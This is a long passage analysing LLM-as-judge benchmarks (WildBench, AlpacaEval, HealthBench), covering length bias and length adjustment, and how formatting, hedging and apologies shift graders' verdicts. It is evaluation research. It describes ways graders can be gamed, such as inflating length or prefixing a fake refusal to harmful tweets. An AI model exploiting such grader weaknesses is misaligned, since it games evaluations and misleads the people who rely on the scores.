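Lin and colleagues tested their scores against Chatbot Arena, a website where people submit prompts and vote for the better of two models' answers. The site turns these votes into Elo ratings, a system that originated in chess. The researchers used the ratings of May 20, 2024 for difficult English prompts and calculated Pearson correlations, which equal 1 when two sets of scores lie on a straight line. They had complete data for 14 models and also reported results for the top six:

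| Measure | Top 6 models | All 14 models |
|---|---:|---:|
| WB-Reward, no tie rule | 0.984 | 0.973 |
| WB-Reward, K = 500 | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| WB-Score | 0.955 | 0.940 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.909 | 0.925 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.892 | 0.951 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.865 | 0.952 |
| Average answer length | 0.472 | 0.554 |

The paper's abstract gives the figures for the top six models, 0.98 for WB-Reward and 0.95 for WB-Score, both well above those of the rival benchmarks. Over all 14 models, WB-Reward is still ahead, but WB-Score falls slightly behind both versions of AlpacaEval 2. Lin and colleagues say they emphasize the top models because future models will compete with those, which is reasonable, but six models is a very small sample.

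The top-six correlations depend heavily on which model is sixth. Allen Institute for AI's *WildBench*, the benchmark's code repository, lists the models in each group. Llama 3 8B is sixth with an Arena rating of 1144, just ahead of Qwen1.5-72B at 1143. Swapping these two models lowers the correlation from 0.98 to about 0.90 for WB-Reward and from 0.955 to about 0.91 for WB-Score. Arena-Hard's correlation also drops, to about 0.86, so WildBench's remain higher, but small differences in the second decimal place mean little.

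The evidence for the tie rule is also weak. The researchers tried several values of K and chose 500 because it gave the highest correlation with human ratings, which they took as a sign that the rule reduces length bias. But the table shows an improvement of only 0.003 over all 14 models and no improvement over the top six. The rank correlation over all 14 fell from 0.978 to 0.974. The rule may well help with individual comparisons, but these figures can't show that.

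The WildBench paper reports that removing checklists lowered WB-Score's correlation over all models from 0.925 to 0.905, but its main table gives 0.940 for the full method. Calculating the correlation from the scores and ratings printed in the leaderboard also gives 0.940, so the 0.925 is probably left over from an earlier version of the analysis. It is unclear whether the 0.905 is too, so the benefit of checklists could be larger or smaller than the stated 0.02.

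### Why a high correlation does not vouch for single verdicts

A model's score is an average over 1,024 tasks, so many of the grader's errors cancel out. Suppose people prefer model A's answer to model B's on 65% of tasks, and the grader agrees with people 70% of the time, whichever model they prefer. The grader will then choose A on 0.65 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.30 = 56% of tasks. It will get about 300 verdicts wrong, but the standard error is only about 1.6 percentage points, so A will almost certainly still come out ahead.

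The benchmark's designers seem to accept that single grades are noisy. *WB-Elo Computation* describes a further ranking, WB-Elo, which compares two models' WB-Scores on each task. A model wins only if its grade is at least 3 points higher, a margin the designers set "to avoid noise", so an 8 against a 6 counts as a tie. Models already on Chatbot Arena start with their Arena ratings, so agreement between WB-Elo and the Arena would not be independent evidence that the grader is accurate.

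The 14 validation models were also fairly easy to rank. They ranged from Gemma 2B to GPT-4 Turbo, and even a crude grader can separate those two. Using WildBench to compare two versions of the same model is harder, because they may differ much more in style than in quality.

Averaging does not remove bias, and a high correlation may not reveal it. If better models also tend to write longer answers, a grader that rewards length will still rank them in roughly the right order. The average length of a model's answers alone had a correlation of 0.55 with Arena ratings.

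That figure also raises a doubt about using the Arena as a standard. Stronger models may simply have had more to say, but voters may also like long or nicely formatted answers. Lin and colleagues suggest that users who prefer concise answers set a smaller K if matching the Arena's rankings is not their priority, which implies that Arena voters are more tolerant of length. If voters and the grader both favor a certain style, that shared bias raises the correlation between them, even though a test of the grader should expose it.

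The WildBench paper nevertheless calls the benchmark "robust to length bias" and gives two examples. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B write answers of nearly the same average length, 2,965 and 2,983 characters, yet they rank 33rd and 5th of 40 models. Yi-1.5-6B writes the fourth-longest answers, at 3,322 characters, and ranks only 29th.

These examples show only that factors other than length affect the score. Comparing the two Llama models can't reveal an effect of length because their answers are almost equally long. Yi-1.5-6B might have ranked even lower with shorter answers. Editing answers to change their length but not their content would be a better test.

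A leaderboard in *DRIFT* (2025), a paper on training models from signs of user dissatisfaction, shows the opposite pattern. Among its eleven models with the highest Elo ratings, those with longer average answers tended to have higher WildBench scores, with a correlation of 0.81. This doesn't prove bias either, since better answers may need more words, but it shows that two selected examples are weak evidence.

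### From GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o

The Allen Institute for AI's instructions name GPT-4 Turbo as the grader for both metrics, but some researchers use GPT-4o instead. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025), for example, used it to compare answers to WildBench tasks. A WildBench result may therefore be based on either model's judgments.

Published WildBench scores for the same model can differ considerably. GPT-4o scored 65.3 in the original paper and 59.3 in *DRIFT*, while Claude 3 Opus scored 63.1 and 51.7. A different weighting of the task categories cannot explain these gaps, because each model scored below its original overall score in all five of *DRIFT*'s categories. A different grader is an obvious possible cause. A new model's score from one paper therefore can't be fairly compared with an old model's score from the other.

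Lin and colleagues tried GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as graders, found very similar results and recommended using just one to save money. This gave them reason to think that changing the grader would do little harm to the ranking. But they did not include GPT-4o in that comparison, and graders that produce similar rankings can still give quite different scores.

WildBench is also included in Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, an open-source framework for running many benchmarks through one interface. Stanford moved the framework into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) notes that all HELM leaderboards let readers inspect every request and response as well as the averages. Stanford AIMS Lab's *WildBench* page provides item-level grades for 71 models.

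### How recent papers use the benchmark

Papers on training methods often use WildBench to show that a new method improves a model's answers. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on training models with yes-or-no feedback, reports that its version of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, performed about as well as o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 on WildBench and two other benchmarks, at less than 5% of the running cost. Such a claim depends heavily on the grader, because training can change the style of a model's answers as well as their substance.

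Researchers also change the grading procedure. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) keeps the checklist but asks the grader for only a single number from −2 to 2, without the written analysis required by the original prompt. Its prompt also tells the grader to judge "style/structure" as well as correctness and helpfulness. A grader that follows this prompt should sometimes prefer the better-presented of two equally correct answers, so the result measures something slightly different from the original WB-Reward.

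*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* uses GPT-4o's preferences as the standard to test whether models that write good answers are also good graders. It finds a rank correlation of 0.939 between the two abilities across 15 models on WildBench. Since GPT-4o's preferences define success, the result cannot show whether those preferences are sound. A model that shared GPT-4o's stylistic preferences might do well both as a writer and as a grader.

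*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) scored three trained versions of Vicuna, an early open chatbot, with both the MT-Bench grader and the WildBench grader. The MT-Bench scores were 30.5, 31.1 and 27.1, and the WildBench scores were 4.6, 4.8 and 0.1. Both graders put the third version last, and neither clearly separated the first two. This agreement gives some support to the order but not to the scores, which are on different scales, and it doesn't show whether people would agree with either grader.

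Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, did ask people. They trained small models to reason before answering and compared each answer with a single GPT-4 reference instead of three baselines. Their best model, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, scored 50.4, compared with 46.2 for GPT-4o and 16.3 for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

Concerned about possible grader bias, they ran a blind human ranking on 50 WildBench prompts. It covered Llama 3.1 70B and two other trained 8B models, one that reasoned before answering and one that didn't:

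| Comparison | WildBench scores | Result of the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 8B with reasoning vs. 70B | 38.1 vs. 16.3 | 8B preferred on 60% of prompts |
| 8B with reasoning vs. 8B without | 38.1 vs. 33.2 | 8B with reasoning preferred on 62% |
| 8B without reasoning vs. 70B | 33.2 vs. 16.3 | 70B preferred on 60% |

People agreed with the grader on the first two comparisons but not on the third, where the grader put the 8B model 17 points ahead. A 30–20 split on only 50 prompts could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that the grader had the order wrong, but it is still hard to reconcile with such a large lead.

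Length is one possible explanation. Bhaskar and colleagues noticed that the 70B model's answers were very short, sometimes a plain list with a few words per item, while both 8B models gave detailed answers. Training had added an average of 166 words and nearly seven bullet points to each answer from the 8B model without reasoning. The extra words come to about 1,000 characters, twice the threshold in WildBench's tie rule. People sometimes preferred the shorter answers, for example on maths problems, but the researchers thought that brevity had hurt the 70B model overall.

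They also worried that GPT-4 Turbo had become too weak a reference, since beating it by a wider margin may no longer reflect a real improvement. When they used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the reference instead, their best model's score fell from 50.4 to −15.8, even though its answers were no worse. A WB-Reward score therefore means little unless the paper also names the reference.

Human checks of this kind appear to be uncommon when the grader, prompt or baseline changes. The conference version of the benchmark paper (Lin, Deng et al., 2025) repeats the original correlations of 0.98 and 0.95, and the official instructions still refer to the Arena ratings of May 2024. Those correlations measure how well GPT-4 Turbo graded the models of that time, so a study that uses GPT-4o as the grader needs its own evidence.

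## Whether longer answers score higher, and why

Longer answers often score higher on open-ended benchmarks, for two possible reasons. They may meet more criteria because they contain more. For example, a five-paragraph reply about a child's fever can include the dose of paracetamol, the signs of dehydration and the symptoms that require an ambulance, each of which may meet a criterion. The grader may also reward length itself, giving a wordy answer credit that it wouldn't give a short answer with the same content. Only rewarding length itself is a grading error, although the extra material can also be a problem if users don't want it.

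How plausible each explanation is depends on the benchmark's format. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 marks one criterion at a time, such as whether the answer recommends seeing a doctor, and the number of paragraphs should not affect that verdict. The grader might still mark a doubtful criterion as met in a long answer, because the answer looks thorough or because one of its many sentences comes close to the criterion. WildBench's grader gives one overall grade, so looking thorough can raise an answer's score directly.

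Longer answers can also lose points. Many HealthBench criteria penalise faults, and an answer that makes more claims has more chances to get one wrong. If longer answers earn more credit, their penalties for false statements can help explain why. The answers probably just contain more if these penalties also rise with length, but the grader is probably being lenient with them if the penalties fall.

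### How to tell the explanations apart

The most direct test is to pad an answer with text that adds no new information, such as a restatement of its advice. If the grader marks more criteria as met in the padded version, it has made a mistake. Padding that adds no information at all is hard to write, though.

A more common approach is to ask one model for brief, normal and detailed answers to the same questions. This keeps the model's ability constant, but the detailed answers also contain more content, so any difference in scores combines the effects of length and content.

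Researchers can also compare models that naturally write at different lengths. If the wordier models score no higher, length probably doesn't raise the grader's scores much. But the models may also differ in ability, and a length bonus could lift a weak, wordy model to an average score.

Regression estimates how much of the difference in scores between answers is associated with length, using existing scores and no new answers. But the estimate also includes the effects of anything that usually accompanies length, such as completeness.

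Most of the evidence on rubric grading comes from the last three approaches, so it shows more clearly how much scores rise with length than why they rise.

### Regression in AlpacaEval and NoeVera

The best-known correction for length comes from AlpacaEval, in which a grader compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. Yann Dubois and three colleagues published a length-controlled version in 2024, after finding that the same model's win rate could change a great deal depending on whether they asked it to be brief or verbose.

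Their solution was a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a win. In simplified form:

log-odds of a win = a + b × d + t

Here a is the model's advantage over the baseline, d is how much longer its answer is, b is the effect of that extra length, and t reflects the difficulty of the task. After fitting the equation to the grader's verdicts, the method sets d to zero and recalculates the win rate. For example, if a is 0.4, extra length adds 0.6, and t is zero, the log-odds are 1.0, which is a win rate of 73%. Setting d to zero lowers the log-odds to 0.4, which is a win rate of 60%.

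The corrected figure estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. It doesn't show that the other 13 percentage points were undeserved, since some longer answers may have won because they were more helpful. WildBench's rule of turning some slight wins into ties is a cruder correction with the same limitation.

Correcting for length sometimes makes almost no difference. Guha Neogi, Mastorakis and colleagues (2026), in *NoeVera*, tested a research assistant for engineers who run language models on servers. Two models graded its answers and those of rival systems. The researchers adjusted all scores to a common answer length of 1,240 words, using a mixed-effects model, a type of regression that allows for differences between groups such as tasks. The adjustment changed scores by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 and didn't change any rankings. This could mean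 either that length mattered little on these tasks or that the systems wrote answers of similar length.

### Asking one model for more detail

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied answer length in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. Their benchmark is in Chinese and uses criteria written by physicians. They asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 clinical cases. The median answer grew from about 506 characters in the concise version to about 1,905 in the detailed version for DeepSeek, and from about 824 to about 2,519 for Qwen.

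Scores rose with length for both models, by an average of 5.8 percentage points per 1,000 characters. They rose even though the benchmark gives no points for a case if the answer contains a safety-critical error, which should make extra claims risky. Zhao and colleagues point out that their instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their length, so the figure measures the combined effect of both changes.

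The researchers then used the measured effect of length to adjust the scores of all ten models in their study. On cases built from real laboratory reports, the ranking stayed the same. On simpler, standardized cases, it mostly stayed the same, but Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 0.453 to 0.407 and lost second place to Kimi-K3, which rose from 0.442 to 0.456. The researchers had measured the effect in only two models and assumed it was the same in the other eight, so they seem right to call the adjusted scores a sensitivity analysis.

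### The HealthBench length adjustment

OpenAI uses a similar method for HealthBench. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, explains that the company ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings and estimated how scores changed with length. It then built a linear adjustment from the result:

s_adj = s − c(L − 2000)

Here s is the original score from 0 to 1, L is the length of the final answer in characters, and c is a coefficient that depends on the benchmark. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses points and a shorter one gains them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the penalties in points on a scale from 0 to 100:

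| Benchmark | Points per 500 characters | Coefficient c |
|---|---:|---:|
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 0.0000294 |
| HealthBench, full set | 2.99 | 0.0000598 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 0.0000784 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 0.0000040 |

For example, a 3,000-character answer that scores 0.60 on the full set loses 1,000 × 0.0000598, or about 0.06, leaving 0.54. On Hard it would lose about 0.08.

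Setting the neutral length at 2,000 characters does not affect rankings, because a different value would move every model's score by the same amount. The exception is a model whose average falls below zero, since HealthBench then reports zero. Only the coefficient determines how much a difference in length affects scores.

OpenAI adjusts scores for length because longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria, and because developers could use length to raise scores without making a model more useful or safer. The company acknowledges that extra length is sometimes valuable. It doesn't tell the models about the penalty, so they can't shorten their answers in response to it.

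The effect of length is about 15 times smaller on Consensus than on the full set, but most of this apparent difference is a ceiling effect. Scores on Consensus are already around 95, which leaves little room for improvement, while recent OpenAI models score between 55 and 64 on the full set. An extra 500 characters recovers roughly 7% of the missing points on the full set and about 4% on Consensus. Consensus uses many of the same conversations as the full set, so a grader that rewarded length itself would presumably do so on both, and a large real difference would have favoured the first explanation. Because most of the difference comes from the ceiling, the coefficients provide little evidence either way.

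The linear adjustment also gives odd results at extreme lengths. It adds 12 points to an empty answer to a question from the full set, and almost 16 to one from Hard. Penalties for omissions would often cancel that bonus, but it is still strange for a medical benchmark to give an empty answer any bonus. The adjustment is more credible for answers of ordinary length, like those OpenAI used to estimate it.

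### Rankings that reverse

The adjustment makes a large difference to OpenAI's own results. These are the scores that OpenAI reports for six of its models on the full set, in order of their original score:

| Model | Mean length in characters | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
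| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |

The models rank in the same order by original score as by length. After the adjustment, GPT-5.1 goes from first to last, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest model, goes from last to second. Anyone who looked only at the original scores would conclude that OpenAI's models had become worse at answering health questions.

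The size of the length penalty determines whether GPT-5.1 stays ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.1 leads by 8.6 points before the adjustment and writes 2,458 more characters, so the two would tie at a penalty of about 1.75 points per 500 characters. The full-set penalty of 2.99 is large enough to put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead. With the Professional penalty of 1.47, GPT-5.1 would still lead by about 57.7 to 56.3.

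Smaller differences in length matter too. Among OpenAI's faster "Instant" models, GPT-5.1 Instant scores 50.8 and GPT-5.3 Instant scores 47.9 before adjusting for length. GPT-5.1 Instant's answers are only 484 characters longer on average, or about 80 words, but OpenAI reports 49.6 for both models after the adjustment.

On HealthBench Professional, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol has the shortest answers of the eight models in the card, at 3,228 characters, and the highest original score, 64.1. GPT-5.1 has the longest answers, at 4,863 characters, and the lowest score, 48.0. Longer answers can't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's lead, and the adjustment widens it.

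Comparisons between companies can also reverse. When GPT-5-mini graded answers that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had written without extended reasoning, Claude led on HealthBench Professional by 67.94 to 62.36. After the adjustment it trailed by 57.76 to 59.08. The two pairs of scores are enough to work out how long the answers were. The Professional coefficient takes away 0.00294 points per character, so:

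- Claude Opus 5 lost 10.18 points, which corresponds to 10.18 / 0.00294 ≈ 3,460 characters above the neutral length, or about 5,500 in total.
- GPT-5.6 Sol lost 3.28 points, which corresponds to 3.28 / 0.00294 ≈ 1,120 characters above it, or about 3,100 in total.

Claude's answers were therefore about 2,350 characters longer on average, so the length penalty lowered its score by 6.9 points relative to GPT-5.6 Sol's and turned a lead of 5.6 points into a deficit of 1.3. The models would tie at a penalty of about 1.19 points per 500 characters, so Claude would have kept its lead if the penalty had been a fifth smaller. An error of that size would not be large for a figure that OpenAI estimated from its own models, so the adjusted result is better read as a near tie than as a win for GPT-5.6 Sol.

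### How much of a training gain is length

Training can make answers longer, so a higher score after training may be partly due to length. *MeditronFO* trained six open models on medical questions and compared each with its original version on the full HealthBench set. After training, all six scored higher and wrote longer answers. *MeditronFO* then checked its results with the length adjustment in OpenAI's public code, which subtracts 1.47 points per 500 characters.

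That is the coefficient for HealthBench Professional, and OpenAI's figure for the full set is about twice as large. The last column of this table applies the larger penalty to the study's published scores and lengths:

| Model before training | Extra characters | Original gain | Gain at 1.47 | Gain at 2.99 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Apertus-70B | 1,810 | +10.0 | +4.6 | −0.9 |
| Apertus-8B | 3,380 | +16.1 | +6.1 | −4.1 |
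| OLMo-2-32B | 2,030 | +15.0 | +9.1 | +2.9 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 2,301 | +3.5 | −3.3 | −10.3 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 2,509 | +15.3 | +8.0 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 760 | +0.8 | −1.4 | −3.7 |

Four of the models keep about half of their gain under the smaller penalty, while EuroLLM-22B and Gemma-3-27B do worse than before training. Only OLMo-2-32B keeps a clear gain under the larger penalty.

We can't conclude that the training achieved almost nothing, because OpenAI estimated its coefficients from its own models, which are much stronger than these, and *MeditronFO* used Gemma-4-31B as its grader. An extra paragraph from Apertus-8B may raise the score by more or less than one from GPT-5. The study could have measured this by asking each original model for longer answers. If that had raised the score as much as the training did, there would be little reason to credit the training.

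In the study, completeness scores rose by 19 to 32 points and accuracy scores by 4 to 7 for the four models with the largest gains. Communication quality scores fell for four of the six models. A grader that simply preferred long answers should have raised communication scores too, so the pattern fits better with answers that covered more ground and were harder to read. However, a criterion that asks for brevity would also legitimately lower the scores of long answers.

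*MeditronFO* also had models choose between pairs of answers to clinical cases and measured how strongly their preferences correlated with relative length. When the trained Gemma-3-27B was compared with Google's MedGemma-27B, the correlations were 0.13 and 0.14 for two graders, so length accounted for about 2% of the variation in preferences. When EuroLLM-9B was compared with its trained version, the correlation was −0.14. The grader tended to favour the trained version less when its answer was relatively longer, which a general preference for length would not produce.

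### A correlation that may mislead

Lin provides the best evidence that a correlation between length and score need not come from the grader. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations in subjects such as chemistry, geography and English. Each of these six configurations then graded every set of answers three times, including the two control sheets described earlier, for a total of 3,456 grades.

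Within a single question, longer answers tended to score higher, with a median correlation between 0.60 and 0.74 for each of the six graders. But writers who gave longer answers did not consistently score higher. Sonnet's answers averaged around 520 characters and Luna's around 230, yet their mean scores were almost equal, at 0.875 and 0.868. At high effort, Luna beat Sonnet by 0.055 with answers less than half as long. The best and worst writers, at 0.934 and 0.790, were both versions of Luna and wrote answers of nearly the same length.

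A simple example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a question is worth 4 points and the six answers look like this:

| Writer | Length in characters | Points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Luna, first answer | 180 | 2 |
| Luna, second answer | 230 | 3 |
| Luna, third answer | 280 | 4 |
| Sonnet, first answer | 420 | 2 |
| Sonnet, second answer | 520 | 3 |
| Sonnet, third answer | 620 | 4 |

Each writer needs more words to make more points, so length and score rise together within each writer's answers. But Sonnet uses about twice as many words as Luna to make the same points and scores no higher. Across all six answers, the rank correlation between length and score is 0.48, even though the grader counted only points and ignored length. This conflict between the pattern within groups and the pattern between them is an example of Simpson's paradox.

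Lin concludes that the graders give credit for the criteria an answer covers, and that longer answers score higher only because they tend to be more complete. This is plausible, but the evidence doesn't rule out a small bonus for length. The correlation in the example is lower than those in the study, and a correlation cannot exceed 0.48 when the two writers have identical scores and every Sonnet answer is longer than every Luna answer. Something else may therefore have contributed. For instance, Sonnet's longer answers could have won narrowly on most questions and lost badly on a few. The size of those wins and losses affects mean scores but not rank correlations.

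The comparison also assumes that the two models' answers were equally good. If Luna's were better, a length bonus for Sonnet could have hidden the difference, and no human marker scored the answers. Marks were also high, which left little room for a length bonus to show. The result is strong evidence against a large preference for length when a grader has an explicit rubric, but weaker evidence against a small one. It also comes from short exam answers and newer graders, so it may not hold for GPT-4.1 on medical advice of several thousand characters, or for GPT-4o when it gives one overall grade.

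### Whether an adjustment penalises useful content

The main objection to any length adjustment is that it takes points away from answers that are longer because they are better. HealthBench's formula does not distinguish repetition from advice on when to call an ambulance. In *MeditronFO*, some of the largest gains after training were on emergency referrals, where an omission can be dangerous. Training a model to maximise the adjusted score might teach it to leave out this kind of advice.

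The penalty is small compared with what a useful paragraph can add to the score. In the earlier example of the woman who is afraid of insulin injections, the rubric has 22 positive points. A 500-character paragraph that addresses her fear of needles earns 6 of them, which adds 27 percentage points, while the penalty for its length subtracts 3. Even a paragraph that met only a one-point criterion would add 4.5 percentage points, more than the penalty. Omitting something important that the rubric covers therefore doesn't raise a model's score.

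The objection is stronger when the extra material is useful but ordinary. OpenAI set the penalty equal to the average gain from extra length, so if a model elaborates about as productively as OpenAI's models do, the penalty cancels its extra points. This happens even when the model earned those points with correct information that a physician wanted to see. Helpful advice that the rubric omits earns no points and still adds to the penalty.

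On the other hand, the original score gives no weight to the reader's time. OpenAI argues that unnecessarily long answers are less useful to patients and clinicians, and few people would want to read 4,000 characters when 1,800 contain nearly everything they need. Some preference for brevity is reasonable, but applying one coefficient to every conversation is a problem because some users want a quick answer about a missed pill and others want a detailed care plan.

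A better comparison would ask each model for answers of about the same length and grade those, which makes the coefficient largely unnecessary. This takes more work because the models have to write new answers, and some models follow length instructions better than others. A simpler option is to publish the original score, the adjusted score and the mean length together, as OpenAI now does. If a model leads on both scores, as GPT-5.6 Sol does among OpenAI's models on HealthBench Professional, its lead doesn't depend on the adjustment. If the two scores rank models differently, the choice between the rankings depends on how much the reader values brevity.

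## Whether formatting, tone and wording change the verdict

Two answers of equal length can give the same advice in a bulleted list or a paragraph, confidently or with hedges, and in polished or error-filled English. In experiments on GPT-4o, apologies, expressions of doubt and emotional language have all changed verdicts, sometimes a large share of them. The evidence on layout is weaker, and very little of the evidence on any kind of edit comes from GPT-4.1.

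### How the experiment works

The basic test uses the content-preserving edits described earlier. A language model usually writes them, and someone then has to check that the meaning hasn't changed, because a model that makes an answer more casual may also drop a warning. The grader marks the original and edited answers, and the researcher counts the verdicts that changed.

Some verdicts that change after an answer is edited would have changed anyway. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini repeat the same comparisons between pairs of answers to twelve questions. The flip rate, a measure of how often repeated verdicts disagreed, was at most 4% for the three questions on general knowledge but between 28% and 46% for the three on coding. A single changed verdict on an edited coding answer is therefore weak evidence that the edit caused the change.

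The remedy is to grade the original twice and use the second grading as a control. *JudgeSense* (2026) does this for changes to the grading prompt, comparing how well each of 25 graders' verdicts agree when the prompt is reworded and when the identical prompt is run again. Even after correcting for disagreement between identical runs, rewording reduced agreement on almost every task. The same correction works when the answer is edited instead of the prompt.

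Suppose a grader marks 1,000 criteria for a set of original answers. It then marks the same criteria again, once for the same answers and once for edited versions:

| Second grading | Not met → met | Met → not met | Total changed | Net change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Same answers | 36 | 34 | 70 | +2 |
| Edited answers | 65 | 35 | 100 | +30 |

The edit accounts for roughly 30 of the 100 changed verdicts, or 3% of all verdicts. The other 70 or so would have changed without it, a level of inconsistency similar to that of Hisada and colleagues' grader on HealthBench.

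The effect on the score depends on the direction of the changes. Random changes mostly cancel out. When 100 verdicts change at random, the net change is typically around 10 in either direction, so the net gain of 30 met criteria in this example is good evidence of bias. An edit could also change many verdicts equally in both directions, which would leave the average score the same but make individual scores less trustworthy.

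### Layout and markdown

The idea that graders favour visually appealing content, whether or not it is valid, dates from the early research on them. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) cites a study by Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues from the same year for this "beauty bias". Later tests give less clear results.

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Judge Reliability Harness* that formatting changes reduced graders' accuracy more than changes to meaning or wording did. They tested GPT-4o and three other graders on small sets of texts, mostly about ten per test, and counted how often a score matched the expected one. The graders scored student essays from 1 to 6 and gave mostly yes-or-no verdicts on two collections of responses to dangerous requests, HarmBench and FORTRESS. The formatting changes added or removed blank lines, inserted extra spaces and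 indented lines, but left the words the same.

Their own control casts doubt on that conclusion. The table shows the average share of matching scores for the four graders, with the three layout edits combined:

| Text that the graders marked | Essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unchanged text, submitted repeatedly | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| New layout | 42.5% | 55.6% | 78.3% |
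| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |

On the essays, the graders did no worse when the layout changed. On FORTRESS, they did slightly worse with a new layout and much worse with a paraphrase. Only HarmBench shows a sizeable loss from layout alone, and this could be chance because there were so few texts.

The results for GPT-4o alone support the same conclusion. Its essay scores were off by an average of 0.93 points when the text was unchanged. The average errors were 0.5, 0.7 and 1.2 points after the three layout edits, and 0.6 after a paraphrase. The errors were smaller after two of the three layout edits than with no edit, which can only be noise.

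Chatbots differ much less in their use of blank lines and spaces than in their use of markdown, the simple code that produces headings, bold text and bulleted lists. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of markdown with RM-Bench, a benchmark of paired answers, one better than the other. A model wrote a rubric for each request, and GPT-4.1-mini marked both answers against it. The better answer was always concise, while the worse one was concise, detailed in plain text, or detailed with markdown.

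In *Rubrics on Trial*, rubric scores were generally less likely to rank the better answer first when the worse one was detailed or used markdown. The drop was largest for ordinary chat and questions about safety. The paper plots these results without listing the figures. The detailed answers were longer as well as differently formatted, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of markdown.

The grader may have applied the rubric correctly in these cases. If a rubric asks for headings or a thorough explanation, a worse answer that has them deserves credit for them. Yang and colleagues give an example in which an answer that names the wrong capital of Australia scores higher than one that correctly names Canberra, because it meets two style criteria and every criterion counts equally.

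Their solution was to test each criterion before adding it to the rubric. A model writes the best answer it can while violating the criterion, then edits that answer to satisfy it. If the edited version is no better, the criterion is unnecessary. For example, one proposed criterion for a question about prime numbers required at least two steps of reasoning. A correct answer with a one-sentence justification was just as good, so they dropped the criterion.

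Across all style combinations, rubrics built with this test picked the better answer in 68.0% of chat comparisons, against 63.9% for rubrics built without it. On safety questions, the figures were 89.6% and 88.0%. The test reduced but didn't eliminate the accuracy lost from detailed and markdown answers.

### Expressions of uncertainty

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* reports the largest test of how hedging affects GPT-4o's grading. The researchers collected 2,000 answers to factual questions, half from GPT-4 and half from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, along with a reference answer to each question. They had GPT-4o add either a confident phrase, such as "I am confident that", or an uncertain one, such as "I'm not sure, but". People checked the edits and corrected any that sounded unnatural. The LLM graders then judged whether each answer was correct.

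The table shows how often two graders accepted answers that people had judged correct:

| Grader | Source of the answers | Original | Confident phrase | Uncertain phrase |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4 | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o | Bing | 88.9% | 88.9% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Bing | 87.6% | 87.0% | 86.9% |

Adding an uncertain phrase to GPT-4's correct answers lowered the share that GPT-4o accepted by 19 percentage points. The average drop across both sources was about 13 points. Chance can't explain this, because adding a confident phrase changed only 2.7% of GPT-4o's verdicts on GPT-4's correct answers. GPT-4o also rejected more wrong answers when they contained an uncertain phrase, so the phrase seems to have made it stricter overall rather than better at finding errors.

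GPT-4 Turbo, the original WildBench grader, showed almost no such penalty, so replacing it with GPT-4o may introduce a bias against cautious answers.

A hedge can be part of what an answer claims, as in the earlier example of an allergic reaction, but here graders only had to decide whether the answer matched the reference. Hedging barely affected people's accuracy on this task. Nine annotators judged 100 of the answers, with three people assigned to each version. They were right about 87.3% of the originals, 87.3% of the confident versions and 87.0% of the uncertain ones.

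The penalty was smaller when GPT-4o compared two answers and had to pick the correct one. It chose correctly in 93.3% of cases when neither answer had an added phrase, and in 88.3% when only the correct answer expressed doubt. Even a loss of 5 points could matter for a model that hedges more than its competitors.

### Apologies, citations and emotional tone

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had eleven graders, including the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, judge which of two answers was safer. The test used 4,606 answers to 576 prompts on subjects such as misinformation and self-harm. In one example, a user asks for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real, and the answer supplies them. An edited version of that answer begins with an apology and a statement that the chatbot cannot respond, then supplies the same tweets.

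The researchers ran two tests. In one, the grader compared each answer with its own edited version, and the right verdict was always a tie. In the other, it compared answers from two different models, and the researchers measured how much an edit to all of one model's answers changed that model's win rate. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Edit | Net preference for the edited version | Change in a model's win rate |
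|---|---:|---:|
| Apology at the start | +83 | +13 |
| Fake source | −4 | −7 |
| Longer wording, same meaning | −14 | −1 |
| Offer of further help at the end | 0 | 0 |

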